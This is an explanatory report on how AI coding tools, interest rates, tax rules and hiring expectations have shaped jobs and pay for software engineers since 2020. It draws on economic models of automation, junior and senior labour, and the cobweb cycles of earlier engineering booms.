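# AI Hype and the Market for Software Engineers: Evidence on Jobs, Pay and Expertise

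## Software engineering jobs, AI hype and the hiring cycle since 2020

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs, and employers in many industries hire them. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) followed 5,414 large multinational firms, only a quarter of them in information technology, and found that software engineers made up 5.7% of the workforce.

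The market for software engineers boomed in 2021, slumped from 2022 and has partly recovered since 2025. AI companies released tools that write code over the same years, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the slump because several things changed at once. The tools changed the work of programming. Employers also formed expectations about what the tools would soon be able to do, and some hired less because of those expectations alone. Meanwhile, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, just after the pandemic had pushed technology hiring unusually high.

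### The engineers and their working week

Most software engineers are product engineers, who build and maintain ordinary products and systems, such as a bank's payment app or a retailer's stock database, rather than AI models. Writing new code takes up less of their week than outsiders tend to assume. In mid-2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers how they had spent their last five working days (*Time Warp*, 2025). Meetings and other communication took about 12% of the time, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. Tests, documentation, security rules, support tickets and similar work took up much of the rest.

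Only 8% of invited developers completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive at the time, so the exact shares are uncertain. The evidence is stronger that developers spend only a small part of their week writing code. Across the surveys collected in *Knowledge Activation* (2026), active coding takes roughly 11 to 16% of the week, and researchers who observed 78 professionals for 3,148 working hours found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. The share depends heavily on what counts as coding. In one industry survey, it rises above 60% when debugging and tidying up existing code are included.

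Junior engineers have less experience than senior engineers, but the dividing line varies between studies. A junior engineer typically gets a small, defined task, such as fixing a fault or adding a field to a form, then writes the code and sends it to a colleague for review. A senior engineer decides how to divide up a system, reviews other people's changes, teaches, and is responsible when the system breaks. One senior engineer, in a video diary quoted in *Reel Life vs. Real Life* (2021), put code review at 60% of the job. That is a single anecdote, but hiring records show a similar division of labour. Before AI coding tools reached large firms, 72% of the junior technical staff hired by the firms Raymond and Dillon studied went into code-intensive roles. A tool that writes code therefore affects a larger part of a junior engineer's job than of a senior engineer's.

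Machine learning engineers train, adapt or run AI models. They prepare data, launch training runs that may last for days, watch those runs for signs of trouble, and make the finished model answer quickly and cheaply enough for customers to use, a stage called inference. AI researchers invent or improve the models, mostly at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable ones. Their routine has changed fastest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run coding agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves, all day and often several at a time, while people still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs.

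Stories about soaring AI salaries mostly cover researchers and machine learning engineers, while those about layoffs and vanishing entry-level jobs mostly cover product engineers. The press calls both groups "software engineers" or "tech workers", which explains some of the apparent contradiction between these stories.

### From line completion to coding agents

The first widely used AI programming tools were coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while a person programs. Large firms mostly bought GitHub Copilot. The version that Raymond and Dillon studied mainly proposed the next line or whole function as the programmer typed, and answered questions in a chat window about how existing code worked or why it was failing. Coding agents, which came later, take an instruction, edit the files, run the program, read the error messages and try again until the tests pass. Anthropic's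 Claude Code, a leading coding agent, had no version for large companies until August 2025.

A common measure of this progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and times them, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than the person. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half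 months later.

The uncertainty range for the Opus 4.6 figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long, and by May 2026 METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Its researchers then used a harder set of tasks and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

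By late 2026, agents often finish programming jobs that would take a person a day or more. It is less clear how much of an engineer's actual day they can take over, because METR's timed tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR compares the agents with people who are new to the project. An engineer who has worked on one company's code for three years knows which customer depends on which odd behaviour, and much of that knowledge is not in any file an agent could read.

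Figures from inside the labs are consistent with this. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes. The comparison is weakened by the fact that METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which come from converting a general index of benchmark scores into time. Naam also had no comparable figures from Anthropic. Still, the conversion alone probably does not explain a gap that wide, and requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens the horizon considerably.

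### What "hype cycle" means

The phrase "hype cycle" comes from Gartner, a consultancy, which since 1995 has drawn expectations of new technologies as a curve that climbs from a trigger to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", drops into a "Trough of Disillusionment" and rises again to a plateau of routine use. Gartner describes the curve as "an objective map" in material accompanying its *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025), although its disclaimer classes its publications as opinions, not statements of fact. Nobody has shown that technologies generally follow the curve. When The Economist traced breakthrough technologies in 2024, it estimated that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never climbed out.

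Gartner now places AI agents at the peak of its hype cycle. Its *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. In October, Gartner (2026) forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. The 60% figure measures intentions, and the 40% figure is a prediction. A company can abandon an agent project because the agents are poor, because its own data are disorganised, or because a better agent has come out.

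An AI hype cycle is a period of rising expectations, spending and hiring around AI, followed by a correction. Calling the present boom "hype" therefore assumes that expectations have outrun results. Suppose a firm stopped recruiting junior engineers in 2024 because its managers thought agents would soon do the work. Its hiring record alone would not show whether they were right. If agents still can't do the work by 2027, the firm will be short of trained people, and the applicants it turned away will still have missed out on those jobs. Evidence about what the tools can do therefore needs to be treated separately from evidence about what employers believe.

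### The boom, the slump and the partial recovery

After a brief hiring freeze in the spring of 2020, technology companies recruited hard because the pandemic had moved shopping, work and entertainment online and interest rates were near zero. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, the monthly technical hiring rate, meaning new technical hires divided by existing technical staff, rose from 2.5% to 3.0% during 2021. For a firm with 1,000 technical staff, that is an increase from 25 to 30 hires a month. The rate began to fall in March 2022.

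That same month, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates to bring down inflation, and it took them from near zero to above 5% by the middle of 2023. Software is unusually sensitive to interest rates because firms pay engineers now and collect the revenue years later. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $82 today at an interest rate of 2% and about $61 at 5%. Some projects that made financial sense in 2021 no longer did, and start-ups that relied on investors had less funding available.

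Overhiring is a separate explanation, though the two worked together. Many companies had recruited as if the surge in online activity would last, and when it faded they had more engineers than work. If overhiring led to the cuts, the firms that grew most in 2021 should have cut back most in 2022, and Raymond and Dillon's data fit that pattern. Firms that later bought Copilot had a steeper rise in 2021 and a steeper drop throughout 2022 than other firms, before the business version of the tool was on sale.

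A US tax change took effect in the same year. Section 174 of the tax code, which covers research spending, counts software development as research. Until the end of 2021, a company could deduct its engineers' salaries from its income in the year it paid them. For tax years starting in 2022 or later, the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 required companies to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. In the first year, they could deduct only a tenth of their domestic spending. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on the salaries of engineers in the US now had a taxable income of $900,000 and, at the 21% corporate rate, owed $189,000 in tax. Many companies had expected Congress to cancel the rule in time and faced the higher tax bills only when they filed their returns in 2023. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research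 and kept the fifteen-year rule for foreign work.

The tax rule surely hurt small, unprofitable software firms. It is a weaker explanation for the slump as a whole, because its effect shrank each year as deductions from earlier years accumulated. A US tax rule also doesn't readily explain why hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs weakened in Britain from 2022, as researchers found there. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review of the evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that finding. It also lists remote work as a possible cause, because it slows learning on the job and so makes beginners less worth hiring.

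OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after technical hiring had turned down. GitHub began selling Copilot to businesses in January 2023, and adoption among the firms in the sample rose gradually to 62% by mid-2025. AI models in 2022 were too limited and had too few users to have started the slump. AI could still have deepened it later, and SIEPR's reviewers consider a direct effect more plausible from 2024, when the models were better and more widely used. But hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% of technical staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

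The partial recovery of 2025 and 2026, most visible in job adverts for developers, is also hard to attribute to any one cause. It followed the Federal Reserve's first rate cuts in September 2024 and overlapped with the restored tax deduction and the release of much more capable coding agents.

### How researchers try to separate the causes

Most studies of the question need a measure of which workers AI could affect. AI exposure scores an occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. A researcher lists the tasks, judges each one against what AI can do, and ranks the occupations, often into five equal groups. Programming ranks near the top and roofing near the bottom. The score doesn't measure whether employers use AI. Highly exposed jobs are also often office jobs that people can do from home, and many are in technology companies, where the interest-rate shock hit hard. A fall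 in exposed jobs after 2022 could therefore reflect AI or any of these other traits.

A study's findings can also depend on whether it counts hires, separations (layoffs and resignations) or total staff. Suppose a firm with 1,000 engineers hires 30 a month while 20 resign. If it cuts hiring to 20, job seekers find a third fewer openings, but a count of employees would show only that the firm had stopped growing, and a count of layoffs would show no change.

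To separate the effect of a tool from everything else that happened in the same years, economists often use difference-in-differences. They compare the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. In this invented example the figures are the engineers each group of firms hired in a year:

| | Before the tool | After the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that bought it | 60 | 40 | −20 |
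| Firms that did not | 50 | 35 | −15 |

Buyers of the tool hired 20 fewer engineers in the later year than in the earlier one, and non-buyers hired 15 fewer. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −20 minus −15, or −5, which attributes 15 of the buyers' 20 lost hires to the general slump and five to the tool. Comparing buyers only with themselves a year apart would attribute all 20 to the tool. Comparing the two groups only in the later year, when buyers hired five more engineers than non-buyers, would make the tool seem harmless or even helpful.

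The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, a condition economists call parallel trends. The firms in Raymond and Dillon's study did not meet it. Those that later bought Copilot had boomed more in 2021, so they had further to fall whatever software they bought, and a simple comparison would have counted that extra fall as an effect of AI.

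## What economic theory predicts for engineers' jobs

Economists cannot tell from theory alone whether better coding tools will raise or lower the number of engineers. The answer depends mostly on how much more software customers buy when it becomes cheaper. Economists can explain how a tool that helps junior engineers most can reduce demand for them, and how a firm can cut hiring because of AI before AI has taken over any of its work.

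### Automated tasks and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks that either people or machines perform. For an app, the list might include agreeing on what the customer needs, designing the system, and writing, testing and repairing the code. When a machine takes over one of these tasks, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). If the machine does the task more cheaply, the app costs less, so the firm sells more and needs more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which adds to the demand for workers (the reinstatement effect). Computers, for example, created the task of programming while they were replacing clerical work. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015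 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

A firm's wage bill equals its value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) multiplied by the share of value added that goes to workers. A hypothetical software company has value added of $100 million. People do 80% of its tasks, which all have equal weight, so its wage bill is $80 million. If AI takes over a tenth of all the tasks, the workers' share falls to 70%, and the wage bill shrinks unless value added rises to about $114 million. If new work, such as checking what agents produce, brings the share back up to 75%, value added of about $107 million is enough to keep the wage bill at $80 million.

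Automation can therefore hurt workers most when it is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces them without lowering prices enough to bring in many new orders. An agent that cost nearly as much to run as a junior engineer's salary would be an example. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that in the US, displacement was stronger and the creation of new tasks weaker in the 30 years before their study than in the decades before that. They infer this from changes in the share of each industry's income that goes to workers, and their data predate generative AI.

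### A worked example with 1,000 engineers

The figures in this example are invented. An engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 30% of them, or 12 hours, on coding. (The real share depends on what counts as coding.) If AI doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes 6 hours of coding and 28 hours of everything else, or 34 hours in all. In 40 hours the engineer then produces 40/34 times as much as before, an increase of only about 18%, because the other 70% of the job goes no faster.

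Suppose competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price of software falls by 15%. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant, customers buy 1.176^e times as much software. Each engineer produces 1.176 times as much, so firms need 1.176^(e−1) times as many engineers. The last column of the table shows the limiting case, in which AI does all the coding and each engineer produces 1.43 times as much.

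| Elasticity of demand (e) | Engineers if coding takes half the time | Engineers if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 922 | 837 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,085 | 1,195 |
| 2 | 1,176 | 1,429 |

The break-even elasticity is 1, no matter how good the tool is. A better tool makes the gain or loss in jobs larger, so two people who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether it will create or destroy engineering jobs.

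The result depends heavily on firms passing on the whole saving. If they cut the price by only about 8% and keep the rest as profit, jobs grow only if the elasticity of demand is above 2. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment falls from 1,000 engineers to 960 instead of rising to 1,085. The example also assumes that the AI is free and that wages stay the same. However, running agents can be expensive, and if engineers are scarce, some of the extra demand raises pay instead of employment. A few specialists may collect much of that increase through the superstar effect, in which the best performers in a growing market take a disproportionate share of the income. The doubling of speed is also an assumption, since experiments have measured anything from large gains to a slowdown.

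The share of coding in the job also does not stay at 30%, because employers rewrite jobs as the tools spread. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) measured the AI exposure of jobs in US adverts. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the content of comparable jobs explained about 40% of the decline in exposure, and most of the rest came from firms advertising a different mix of jobs.

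The example also assumes that faster coding has no effect on the quality of the engineer's other work. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas and Shukla, 2026) explains an alternative by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together, so one bad task spoils the product. It is called the O-ring model, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose an engineer divides 40 hours equally between design, coding, testing and review, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. If AI takes over the coding at a quality of 5, half the engineer's, the engineer can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three tasks, and output rises to about 11,850.

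In this model, an AI that codes worse than the engineer still makes the engineer more productive and usually better paid. Whether firms then employ more or fewer engineers depends on how many customers want the extra output.

### The elasticity of demand for software

Economists have no settled estimate of this elasticity for software as a whole. The argument for a high figure is that many useful programs don't exist because they would cost too much to build. A retailer won't pay $1 million for a stock-tracking tool that would save $900,000, but it will if the price falls to $850,000. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) makes this case for coding agents, which could also make it cheaper to adapt software after release. The same paper treats it as an open empirical question whether total demand would grow proportionally more than costs fall.

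The best historical evidence comes from other industries. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) used two centuries of US data on textiles, steel and cars, and found that productivity and employment rose together for a century or more before further productivity gains began to cut jobs. The relationship reversed because demand became less elastic. Bessen's VoxEU summary, *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, explains why this pattern may be common. While a product is expensive, most people's wants are unmet, so a price cut brings in many new buyers. As the price falls, fewer wants remain unmet, and eventually further cuts bring in hardly any new buyers.

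Software may still be in the early part of this curve. Programming languages and free libraries greatly reduced the labour needed to write a given program, yet the number of programmers grew for decades. That history is weaker evidence than it seems, because computers also became cheaper and the internet spread over the same period, which would have increased demand for software at any price. Different kinds of software are probably also at different points on the curve. A company needs only one payroll system, however cheap, but small businesses may want many tools that nobody has built yet. A firm that cuts its prices also takes customers from its rivals, so the elasticity it observes in its own sales is likely to be higher than that of the whole market.

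An elasticity above 1 may not protect engineers if AI can do whole jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill a position with either a person or an AI worker. At an elasticity of 1.5, the worked example gives 85 extra engineers, but unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. Reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs that people lose, and layoffs for the other 8.6. At an elasticity of 4 or 8, unemployment rises by less than one point, although AI still does about a third of the work. The worked example assumes that every additional program needs an engineer for the 70% of the work that AI can't do, whereas firms in the simulation can give the additional work to AI as well. The size of these losses depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the comparison suggests that the break-even elasticity rises as agents improve.

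### Why a tool can help juniors most and cut demand for them

AI may lead firms to hire fewer junior workers, even though in several experiments it gave the least experienced the largest gains in speed or quality, which might be a reason to hire more of them. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) explains why with a model in which juniors do a firm's simpler tasks and seniors the more complex ones. AI takes over some of the simplest tasks and speeds up people's work on the others, helping juniors more than seniors.

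A hypothetical firm has 100 tasks. Fifty juniors do the 50 simplest, and 50 seniors do the rest. AI takes over ten of the junior tasks, leaving work for 40 juniors. It also makes those juniors 25% faster, so the firm needs only 32. This speed makes it cheaper to use juniors for four tasks that seniors used to do, with one junior on each. The firm ends up with 36 juniors and 46 seniors. Each junior is more productive, but the firm needs 28% fewer of them for the same output.

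In the model, junior employment falls when the firm needs its tasks in roughly fixed proportions, as a software release needs design, code and tests. The exception is when AI helps juniors so much more than seniors that juniors take over many senior tasks, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of this in job adverts. They also hold the firm's output fixed, which leaves out output growth, the main way the lost jobs could return. In the invented firm, sales would have to grow by about 39% to bring the number of juniors back to 50.

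AI output also needs checking by people who can recognise a mistake. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, argue that early AI tools were most useful for the narrow, routine tasks that firms typically give to junior developers. Firms may therefore want more supervision from seniors and less code from juniors. They can also demand more experience for the same job title, which is quicker than reorganising a team. The argument covers only the first years after ChatGPT's release, and Westby and colleagues accept that cheaper software may eventually create new kinds of entry-level work.

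Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested part of this theory on managers. If AI is replacing juniors on simple tasks, managers should be more willing to use it for simple work than for complex work. If firms need fewer juniors only because each one produces more, the difficulty of the work should make no difference. Managers at 1,435 German firms imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. Half of them, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks such as data maintenance, and the rest read about tasks that require judgement. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a beginner at about 3.2 for the standardised tasks and roughly half a point lower for the complex ones. This difference supports the explanation that AI is replacing juniors on simple tasks. But the managers were judging an imagined case, and only 15% of the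 firms were in information and communications technology.

A job's exposure to automation also depends on how many tasks it includes. Imas and Shukla give the example of a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the employee has 19 other tasks, the firm still needs the employee and saves little. If it is the employee's last remaining task, the firm saves the whole wage. They apply this to truck drivers and warehouse staff, and think knowledge workers with many different tasks are safer. Junior engineers, whose work consists largely of small, defined coding tasks, are probably more exposed than senior engineers on this measure.

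### Juniors as the supply of future seniors

A firm that stops hiring juniors also reduces the number of people who can become seniors. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models this by assuming that juniors learn by working and that all seniors were once juniors. In an invented example of how the model works, an industry has 350 units of work a year and employs 100 seniors, who each do two units, and 150 juniors, who each do one. Every year 12 seniors leave and 12 juniors replace them. Another 30 juniors leave the industry, so firms hire 42 new ones to keep the total at 150.

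Then AI makes everyone 20% more productive, while the amount of work stays the same. The seniors now do 240 units, and 92 juniors can do the remaining 110. After the year's promotions and departures the industry still has 108 juniors, so firms hire nobody and dismiss 16. By the following year, the number of seniors has fallen to 95 and firms need new juniors again. They hire 35 that year and every year after. Hiring stays 17% lower than before the change, but anyone who looks for a first job in the year of the change finds none.

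In the long run the industry returns to three juniors for every two seniors, because that ratio depends only on how fast people learn and leave. Friebel and colleagues find that if AI also helps juniors learn faster, the ratio falls permanently, because the industry then needs fewer trainees to fill each senior post. A large enough jump in productivity can also make hiring swing repeatedly between freezes and surges, as in the cobweb model, where students choose a career based on current pay and graduate after the market has changed.

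These results assume a fixed amount of work and no cost for hiring or dismissing people, so real adjustments should be slower and, if demand for software grows, smaller. There may also be a loss of expertise that job counts don't measure. Ide (2025) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that juniors who no longer work beside the most productive seniors learn less from them, which can reduce the future supply of the expertise that AI makes more valuable.

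### Cutting hiring because of what AI might do

Hiring a junior is partly an investment, and its value depends on what the manager expects. In another invented example, a junior costs $60,000 to train and then returns $30,000 a year, after salary, for three years, so the firm makes $30,000 on the hire. If the manager thinks there is a probability p that AI will automate the job after the first of those years, the expected profit falls to $30,000 − $60,000p, because the firm would lose the last two years' returns. The expected profit is zero at p = 0.5. A manager who puts the probability at 60% expects to lose $6,000 and does not hire, even if AI does nothing useful today and the forecast later proves wrong.

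Higher interest rates make managers even more cautious, because the returns come later than the training costs. With future returns discounted at 5% a year, the break-even probability of automation falls from 50% to 41%. A manager who thinks automation is 45% likely would hire at an interest rate of zero but not at 5%. Interest rates and expectations about AI can therefore jointly prevent a hire, and it would be wrong to attribute that lost job to only one of them.

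The possibility of waiting lowers the threshold further. A firm should usually expect more than break-even before making an investment it can't undo, because waiting gives it time to see how the technology develops. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this principle to companies' purchases of AI systems, and training a junior is a similar investment. Suppose the manager can leave the post empty for a year, at a cost of $6,000 in delayed work, and then hire only if AI hasn't automated the job. Waiting is the better choice whenever p is above 0.2, so a manager can reasonably refuse to hire even while thinking that the job will probably survive. This holds only if the firm can still find a suitable junior on similar terms a year later.

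In Hosseini and Lichtinger's own model of expectations, a firm that expects to make layoffs next year counts the cost of dismissing people when it hires today. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an employee costs $100,000 in salary and $10,000 to recruit, and that a later dismissal would cost $20,000 in today's money. The effective cost of hiring rises from $110,000 to $130,000. If output grows with the square root of the number of staff, the firm employs about 28% fewer people. This could explain why junior employment began to fall at AI-adopting firms soon after ChatGPT's release, even though automation usually takes much longer to affect jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger could not test the explanation directly with their data, and they add that the fall may be temporary if firms have overestimated what AI will soon be able to do.

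Some employers have such expectations. Before the experiment, Rost and Stephany asked the German managers in their study how AI would affect hiring at their own firms over the next two years. For entry-level staff, 31.3% expected a decrease and 5.5% an increase. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a decrease and 10.1% an increase. Most expected no effect on either group.

Employers who expect automation may also invest more in the staff they have. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment in which tax-advice employers who received information about automation were more likely to plan further training. Tax advisers in the study charge according to a fixed fee schedule, so they can't win business by cutting prices as a software firm might. Retraining also changes the calculation for hiring a junior engineer. If the junior in the first hiring example could move to other work worth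 $15,000 a year after automation, the firm would lose $30,000 instead of $60,000, and the hire would at least break even no matter how likely automation was.

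## What earlier technology booms did to engineers

The closest precedent for the AI boom is the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. The market for engineers had already been swinging between shortage and glut since the 1950s, and economists first explained the pattern by studying those earlier swings.

### The cobweb model

Training an engineer takes four or five years. When demand jumps, as it did when the US founded NASA in 1958, employers can't quickly find more engineers, so they bid up pay. Kuehn and Salzman add that firms can't easily find substitutes for engineering skills, which pushes pay up further.

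*A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) models the US market from 1948 to 1972. In the model, students choose their degrees based on current salaries. High pay attracts a large class, which drives pay down when it graduates. Fewer students then enrol, and four years later employers complain of a shortage again. The swings shrink over time, so a graph of pay against the number of engineers spirals inwards like a cobweb.

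In an invented example, 10,000 engineers graduate each year and start on $100,000. Every extra $10,000 of starting pay attracts another 2,000 students, and every extra 1,000 graduates lowers starting pay by $4,000. The first assumption means that a 10% rise in pay brings in 20% more students, the low end of the range that *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor* gives for specific professions. Then a new industry appears, and employers will offer $20,000 more in starting pay for any given number of graduates.

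| Year | Engineers graduating | Starting pay | Students enrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $120,000 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 14,000 | $104,000 | 10,800 |
| 8 | 10,800 | $116,800 | 13,360 |
| 12 | 13,360 | $106,560 | 11,312 |

Students who enrol in year 0 expect $120,000 and get $104,000. Their disappointing pay discourages others from enrolling, so the next class is smaller and graduates into a shortage, earning $116,800. That salary attracts another large class, and the cycle repeats. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before, so the market slowly settles at about 12,200 graduates and a salary of $111,100. If 1,000 extra graduates lowered pay by $5,000 instead of $4,000, the swings would never shrink.

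Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, re-estimated Freeman's model of engineering enrolment and extended it to 1986. Enrolment fell in the early 1970s, then climbed to a record, and the number of first-year students peaked in 1982. The model tracked these movements closely. Research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' income were important, while the size of the college-age population made no significant difference.

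In 1969, a new engineer with a bachelor's degree earned 1.23 times as much as a humanities or social science graduate, according to Freeman (1981), in *Implications of the Changing U.S. Labor Market for Higher Education*. By 1981 the ratio was 1.64. Engineers' starting pay had barely kept up with inflation since 1975, so most of the change came from the falling pay of other graduates. These figures are good evidence that students follow pay, but weaker evidence that they fail to look ahead, since a student who had thought carefully about the future would probably also have preferred engineering in 1981.

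### Whether students look ahead

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested that assumption. In their model, students compare the earnings they expect over a whole engineering career with what other professions offer. They also know that a large graduating class will lower their pay, so fewer enter when many students are already in engineering school. In the invented example, students who reasoned this way would see that 14,000 graduates couldn't all earn $120,000. About 12,200 would enrol in year 0, and pay would fall to $111,100 and stay there.

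According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, Ryoo and Rosen tested whether students form expectations from current pay alone, which produces the cobweb, or from past pay, estimated future pay, or both. The data suggested that students look ahead at least in part, so the supply of engineers should swing less than Freeman's model implies. Like Freeman, though, Ryoo and Rosen found enrolment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

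Turning points are much harder to forecast than trends, as the National Academies point out, and they show up in the data only years later. Students can find out how many others have enrolled, but not what year a boom will end. A temporary boom does damage even when students are sensible. Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006), in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, estimated a similar model for Canada, in which students had rational expectations. After a permanent rise in the share of resources going to research, the market adjusted fairly smoothly, completing most of the adjustment in two to eight years on top of the four-year training lag. After a one-time rise, the number of science graduates increased, then fell below its normal level and stayed there for a long time.

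Immigration has shortened the lag. *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (National Academy of Engineering, 2018) reports that since the US expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, firms have been able to change the number of engineers within about a year. That makes the cycles faster and the pay swings smaller. *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, by Bound, Braga and colleagues, simulates a market in which US firms could hire no more foreign computer scientists than they could in 1994. Pay in 2004 would then have been 2.8 to 3.8% higher, and the number of Americans working as computer scientists 7.0 to 13.6% higher. These estimates suggest that part of what looked like students' caution after 1990 may have been the effect of competition from abroad.

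### Workers who joined the dot-com boom

Starting pay is a poor guide to pay over the next fifteen years. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) uses payroll records from 1994 to 2015 to track skilled French workers. Among people who took a first full-time job as a manager or professional by the age of 30, the share who started in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17% before the boom to 31% at its height, then fell back to 19%. The sector included makers of cables and capacitors as well as software firms. Established workers barely moved between sectors, so nearly all of the shift came from people choosing their first job.

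Hombert and Matray compared workers who entered ICT between 1998 and 2001 with people of similar age, sex and type of occupation who started elsewhere in the same years. The ICT group started on 4.6% higher pay but was earning 6.2% less by 2015. Its members' total earnings over the period were 4.3% lower, or about €18,400 less each in 2000 prices, with later earnings discounted at 5% a year.

Pay growth was between 10 and 12 percentage points lower at almost every point of the distribution that Hombert and Matray examined, from the slowest-growing careers to the fastest, so the average doesn't hide a few big winners. The loss was about as large for people who started at fast-growing firms, and slightly larger for those who started at French subsidiaries of American companies.

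Perhaps the boom attracted weaker people, whose limits only became visible once the easy money had gone. In that case, people who joined ICT just before the boom should have done well, since it could not have influenced their choice. Or perhaps the sector simply paid badly after the crash, and then people who joined later should have fallen behind too. Neither explanation fits:

| First job in ICT | Pay gap with other sectors at entry | Pay gap in 2015 |
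|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 | about zero | −6.2% |
| 1998–2001 | +4.6% | −6.2% |
| 2003–05 | −2.2% | close to zero |

Workers who were in ICT during the boom later fell behind in pay, whether or not the boom had attracted them, but those who entered after it did not. Layoffs explain little of this. Boom entrants were more likely to be pushed into a lower-paid job in their first four years, but that accounts for at most 0.7 points of a 10.5-point gap in pay growth. Even boom entrants who were still with their first employer in 2015 had fallen behind workers in other sectors who had also stayed with theirs.

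Hombert and Matray conclude that the skills people learned during the boom quickly went out of date. The loss in pay fell on technical staff, while managers who started in the same sector did about as well as managers elsewhere. It was also larger at firms with a higher share of technical staff. The pattern is persuasive, but they inferred from pay that skills had aged and never measured the skills themselves. Payroll records also miss share options, and people who moved abroad or paid themselves only in dividends dropped out of the data, so some of the boom's biggest winners are probably missing. However, crediting staff with a share of their firm's profits made little difference to the result.

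Hombert and Matray don't argue that the boom itself made skills obsolete. Rapid technical change could have caused both the rush into ICT and the obsolescence of the skills people learned there. But the flow of money made the effect larger. *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), the latest version of their paper, finds that financing went disproportionately to the firms whose workers would later lose the most productivity.

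### Engineers who went into finance

A boom also affects the fields that people leave. In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny argued that the most able people can apply their ability on a larger scale by organising other people's work, so they go where markets are large and contracts let them keep much of what they produce. If they start companies, their innovation makes the economy grow, but growth slows if they become rent seekers, who capture wealth that already exists. Murphy and colleagues found that countries where more students study engineering grow faster, and that countries where more study law grow more slowly. This is only a correlation, and fast growth may itself lead students to choose engineering.

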